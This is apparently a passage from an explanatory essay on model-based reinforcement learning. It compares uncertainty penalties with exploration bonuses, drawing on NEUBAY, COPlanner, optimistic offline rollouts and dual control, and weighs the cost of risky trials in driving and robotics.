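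The bandit example suggests that NEUBAY should gain most from its memory when the data are poor. Ni and colleagues tested a version without memory, and the results only partly support this. On the six poor datasets for running, hopping and walking robots, the average score was 37.1 with memory and 40.3 without, so the policy's success there can't be due to trying things out and remembering the results. In the maze, however, removing the memory lowered the average score from 43.2 to 1.3, and the score on the one poor maze dataset from 74.4 to 5.2. Ni and colleagues suggest that a single observation is often enough to identify which model a walking robot is in, while a robot in a maze has to gather evidence about the layout over many steps.

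The locomotion results are therefore good evidence that a policy can do without a penalty if its rollouts are long enough, but weak evidence for the argument from bandit problems that a policy gains by exploring what is unknown.

### When the controller can collect more data

NEUBAY's policy adapts during an episode, but its models stay fixed. In the online setting, the controller can improve its model with new data, so taking an uncertain action also makes later predictions more accurate, even if the action turns out badly.

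Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, described this conflict in 1960 and called the subject *dual control*. A controller for an unfamiliar system has to control it well with the information it has now, while also experimenting so that it can control it better later. Someone driving a new car might brake harder than necessary on an empty road to learn how the brakes respond, even though this makes the trip less smooth.

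Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, can in principle find the best balance. The calculation has to cover every set of information the controller might have at each step. This is easy for the bandit, which has only about 5,000 combinations of pulls and wins on arm 1, but impossible for a neural network's uncertain predictions of traffic, so designers use approximations.

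A common approximation is to reverse the sign of the penalty. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *COPlanner*, penalise uncertainty when the policy practises inside the model and reward it when the controller acts in the real system. In both cases, the current policy proposes a few actions, and the model predicts several steps ahead for each one. The method then takes the action with the highest

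$$\sum_t \hat r_t + \beta \sum_t u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the variance of an ensemble's predictions. For robots with direct measurements of their state, Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to −2 inside the model and +1 in the real system.

Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 9 and an uncertainty of 4. In the real system, uncertainty is added to the reward, so the actions score 11 and 13 and the controller tries the unfamiliar one. Inside the model, twice the uncertainty is subtracted, so they score 8 and 1 and the policy practises the familiar one. These choices are consistent because, if the prediction of 9 is wrong, trying the unfamiliar action in the real system corrects the model, while practising it in the model would only train the policy on the error.

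Wang and colleagues added this to MBPO. Final performance rose by 16.9 per cent on eight simulated control tasks and by 32.8 per cent on four others. On those four, the method also needed about half as much data. With camera images and a latent world model called DreamerV3, performance rose by 9.6 per cent.

They also tested the two halves separately on four tasks. Seeking uncertainty in the real system greatly improved results on all four. Avoiding uncertainty inside the model helped less, and it sometimes hurt on the two tasks with camera images. In one task with rare rewards, one training run failed to learn at all. When more data are available, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reducing the model's errors rather than avoiding them.

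Uncertainty about the next state isn't always worth reducing, since it may not matter for the task. In *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues reward uncertainty about the return instead. Each model in their ensemble has its own value estimate, and the policy that collects data maximises $\mu + \beta\sigma$, the mean of the predicted returns plus a multiple of their spread. With a negative $\beta$, the same formula gives a cautious policy. They train a second policy with $\beta = 0$ to perform the task, so the final policy isn't rewarded for uncertainty.

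One experiment placed the exploring policy in a chamber with a single exit barely wider than the agent. There was no reward anywhere. With the bonus ($\beta > 0$), the agent escaped more often and covered a much larger area than without it ($\beta = 0$). Without the bonus, all the models could come to predict that no reward existed, and the agent then had no reason to check. The controller that wrongly avoided a safe gap in the next lane had the same problem.

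### Optimism with a fixed dataset

In the offline setting, trying an action inside the model gives no new information about the real system, but Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* that optimism can still help. They train one policy inside the model with a bonus for uncertainty and record its rollouts. They then replace the bonus in those rollouts with MOPO's penalty and use them to help train the final policy.

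In Zhai and colleagues' toy task, an agent moves around a square, and all the data come from a band across the middle. The reward is high in the upper right corner, where uncertainty is also high. MOPO's policy never reached the corner, but theirs did, even though both methods used the same penalty. The penalty had kept MOPO's rollouts away from the corner, so its policy was never trained on the reward there, which was large enough to outweigh the penalty.

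The results on D4RL were mixed. With random recordings, the method scored 40.8 on HalfCheetah, compared with MOPO's 20.7, but 9.2 on Hopper, compared with MOPO's 31.7. The method also relies on the model being roughly right where the optimistic policy goes. If the corner's reward were a model error large enough to outweigh the penalty, the optimistic rollouts would help the final policy find it.

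### When one bad action is too many

In the bandit, a failed trial costs one pull and the game goes on. On a motorway, a failed trial may be a crash. Suppose the first pull of arm 1 breaks the machine with probability $q$, which ends the game and costs a further 1,000. The trial strategy then earns on average

$$(1-q)\times 60.2 - 1000\,q,$$

which is more than 50 only if $q$ is below about 1 per cent. Above that, the Bayesian objective also selects arm 0. It doesn't ignore disasters, but it needs their probabilities to be right.

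Recordings of careful drivers provide little information about such probabilities. If none of the plausible models predicts a crash, the average cost doesn't account for one. A penalty on disagreement has the same weakness when the models all make the same mistake. It has an advantage when only some of them predict a crash, because it can rule out the manoeuvre without an accurate value for $q$.

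A policy with a good average can also fail badly, because the Bayesian objective averages over the models the designer considers possible, and only one of them can be true. If a designer gives a 1 per cent chance to a model in which some manoeuvre always causes a crash, and that model is correct, every car that tries the manoeuvre will crash, rather than one in a hundred.

There is also no reason to explore if the policy can't adapt after deployment. An agent without memory can't use the result of a trial, and in the bandit it averages 50 whichever arm it pulls. Ni and colleagues accept both limits. They recommend NEUBAY for settings where the policy can adapt, and say that designers can put the penalty back where safety is critical.

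Most of the evidence for seeking uncertainty comes from simulators, where a robot that falls over can start again. One driving experiment, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, reported crashes as well as rewards. Liu, Peng and colleagues added a bonus for ensemble disagreement to DreamerV3 and discarded rollouts in which at least a quarter of the steps were unusually uncertain. On a simulated motorway, the average distance driven rose from 391 to 502 metres, but the measure of crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064. If that measure is a total for each drive, crash intensity per metre hardly changed, so the car drove further but not more safely. Liu and colleagues don't report crashes separately for the bonus and the filter, so either could be responsible for the rise.

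A designer can sometimes make trials safer instead of forbidding them. Kahn and colleagues' drone, for example, flew slowly in unfamiliar surroundings. A driving team could test an unfamiliar manoeuvre on a closed track and add the results to the dataset.

The choice therefore depends on how much a policy could improve on the recorded behaviour and how much harm a failed trial would do. If the recordings show random or clumsy behaviour, and the robot can fall safely and try many more times, a strong penalty gives up a lot of possible improvement and prevents little harm. Henaff and colleagues' motorway is close to the opposite case. The recorded drivers all avoided collisions, so a policy that stays near their behaviour gives up little, and a car that crashes while testing a gap has no later steps in which to use what it learned.
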